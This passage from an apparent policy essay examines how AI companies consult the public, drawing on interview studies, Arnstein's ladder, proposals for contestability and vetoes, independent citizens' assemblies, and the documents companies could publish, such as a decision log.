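Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of them at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023, when Meta had only just begun its forums and Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet consulted anyone in this way. They had sent 47 personal invitations, and 12 people refused outright, so the sample leans toward people interested in public participation and willing to discuss it. Even these interviewees could more often list methods they had heard of than describe any they had used.

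The interviewees said that involving the public took time and money, that it was often unclear whose job it was, and that people who took it on got little credit. Some had to justify the work by its effect on revenue, although their own aim was to make systems fairer. They also saw no reason to publish what they did, and one thought that details of the method might count as intellectual property. Another said that five years of critical headlines about the industry had not affected the share price or revenue.

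Groves and colleagues' conclusion that AI companies probably made little use of public participation is now out of date. According to *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, every major AI lab now holds some kind of public consultation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their methods in detail, so concerns about intellectual property did not stop them. But lists of rejected proposals are missing, which suggests that some reluctance to publish remains.

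Later research suggests that consultations became more common without giving participants much more influence. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies. Delgado and colleagues (2023) found that most efforts to involve people came after developers had made the main design decisions. Corbett and colleagues (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to published projects and found that most only informed or consulted people. Suresh and colleagues (2024) described a "participatory ceiling" on communities' control over general-purpose models, and suggested giving them more say over versions built for a particular field. *To be truly participative* similarly reviewed 80 projects and found that the vast majority consulted communities on narrow details.

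These studies cover much more than companies' own consultations. If late and narrow consultation is normal even where no large company has a stake in the answer, agenda control will be common in uncaptured processes too. Finding it in all four processes in the table is then only weak evidence that any one of them was captured.

### Should participants be able to refuse?

Cohen and Suzor argue that better consultation is not enough and that companies' decisions about AI should also be contestable, meaning that the public can challenge a decision and the company has to respond. They say this requires that people can organise, that somebody other than the original decision-maker has power over the outcome, and that challengers have information the company did not select.

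None of the four processes comes close to meeting all three. The participants took part as individuals and had no body to speak for them afterwards, unlike the members of the French climate convention, who met again to grade the government's response. Cohen and Suzor also argue that seeking consensus can hide objections. Most people may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a small group. Anthropic's measure gave weight to both of its opinion groups, but a concern confined to a few dozen people spread across the two could still have missed the cut-off. An appeal procedure would give such people another way to raise their concern, though Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree.

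van Geuns wants binding power, including public oversight boards with a legal veto and a right for affected communities to halt a system that harms them. The case for this is strongest where people cannot avoid the system. In Oakland, the power to refuse surveillance technology gave the public more influence than testimony gave Detroit's residents. *To be truly participative* makes a smaller demand that companies could meet tomorrow, which is to say plainly whether they are asking for advice or sharing authority. Anthropic's invitation to "help us pick rules" would have needed another sentence.

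Sharing authority is expensive. According to the same essay, travel, translation and payments to participants for a crisis-reporting system in Malawi, which community councils are meant to govern, cost more than a typical AI development budget. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, objects that democratising AI in this way uses too many resources and is "morally myopic". He would prefer to make existing administrative and executive processes more democratic. OpenAI's study would also be a poor basis for a veto, because it had about 17 people per prompt and included no discussion of risks.

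Two proposals from autumn 2026 would take control of consultations away from the companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. An independent assembly would remove the AI company as sponsor, and therefore the cause of most of the warning signs in the table. Someone would still have to fund the assembly, and it would need some authority over the companies to do more than advise them.

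The companies' best defence is that they need freedom to experiment early on. Andresen reported that when CIP began working with OpenAI, CIP's founders said the way to find out what works was to run many pilots. OpenAI called its 2025 study an early-stage experiment with clear limitations. A company bound by the results of its first pilot might never run one, or might ask only harmless questions. Critics also rely heavily on what the companies chose to publish. If publishing a flawed process brings more criticism than running a secret one, companies will learn not to publish.

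The defence that a consultation is experimental gets weaker with time. By the end of 2025, Meta had sponsored five forums of its own, which had shown that ordinary people can discuss the subject usefully. Another forum of the same kind would reveal little about whether the company will act on an answer it dislikes. A company that still calls its work experimental could say beforehand what it is testing, for instance whether it can respond to every proposal within six months.

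### What a company could publish

Three documents would be enough to fill the ten unknown cells.

| Document | What it would contain | Cells it would fill |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's contract | Fees, the right to publish, and the sponsor's share of the facilitator's income | Three, on facilitator dependence |
| Decision log | Each request in participants' words, every rewording, the decision, the reason and the date | Five, on selective uptake and on turning statements into rules |
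| Review file | Outside reviewers' comments on the briefing, the organisers' replies and the reviewers' funding | Two, on positions that match funding |

The decision log would be the most useful, because outsiders could use it to calculate selectivity and to see where a request's meaning changed. A dated statement of the company's earlier plans would not fill any cell, but it would help show whether the public had caused a change.

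A company can publish a log of its decisions without revealing how it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released participants' input, which is more sensitive than a list of decisions, and OpenAI's staff had to decide on each proposal anyway. A log might disclose an unreleased product, as Meta's might have with chatbot memory, but the company could hold back that entry until the launch. Before the consultation begins, the company would need to promise to publish the log, because otherwise it could wait for the results and release the log only if it is flattering.
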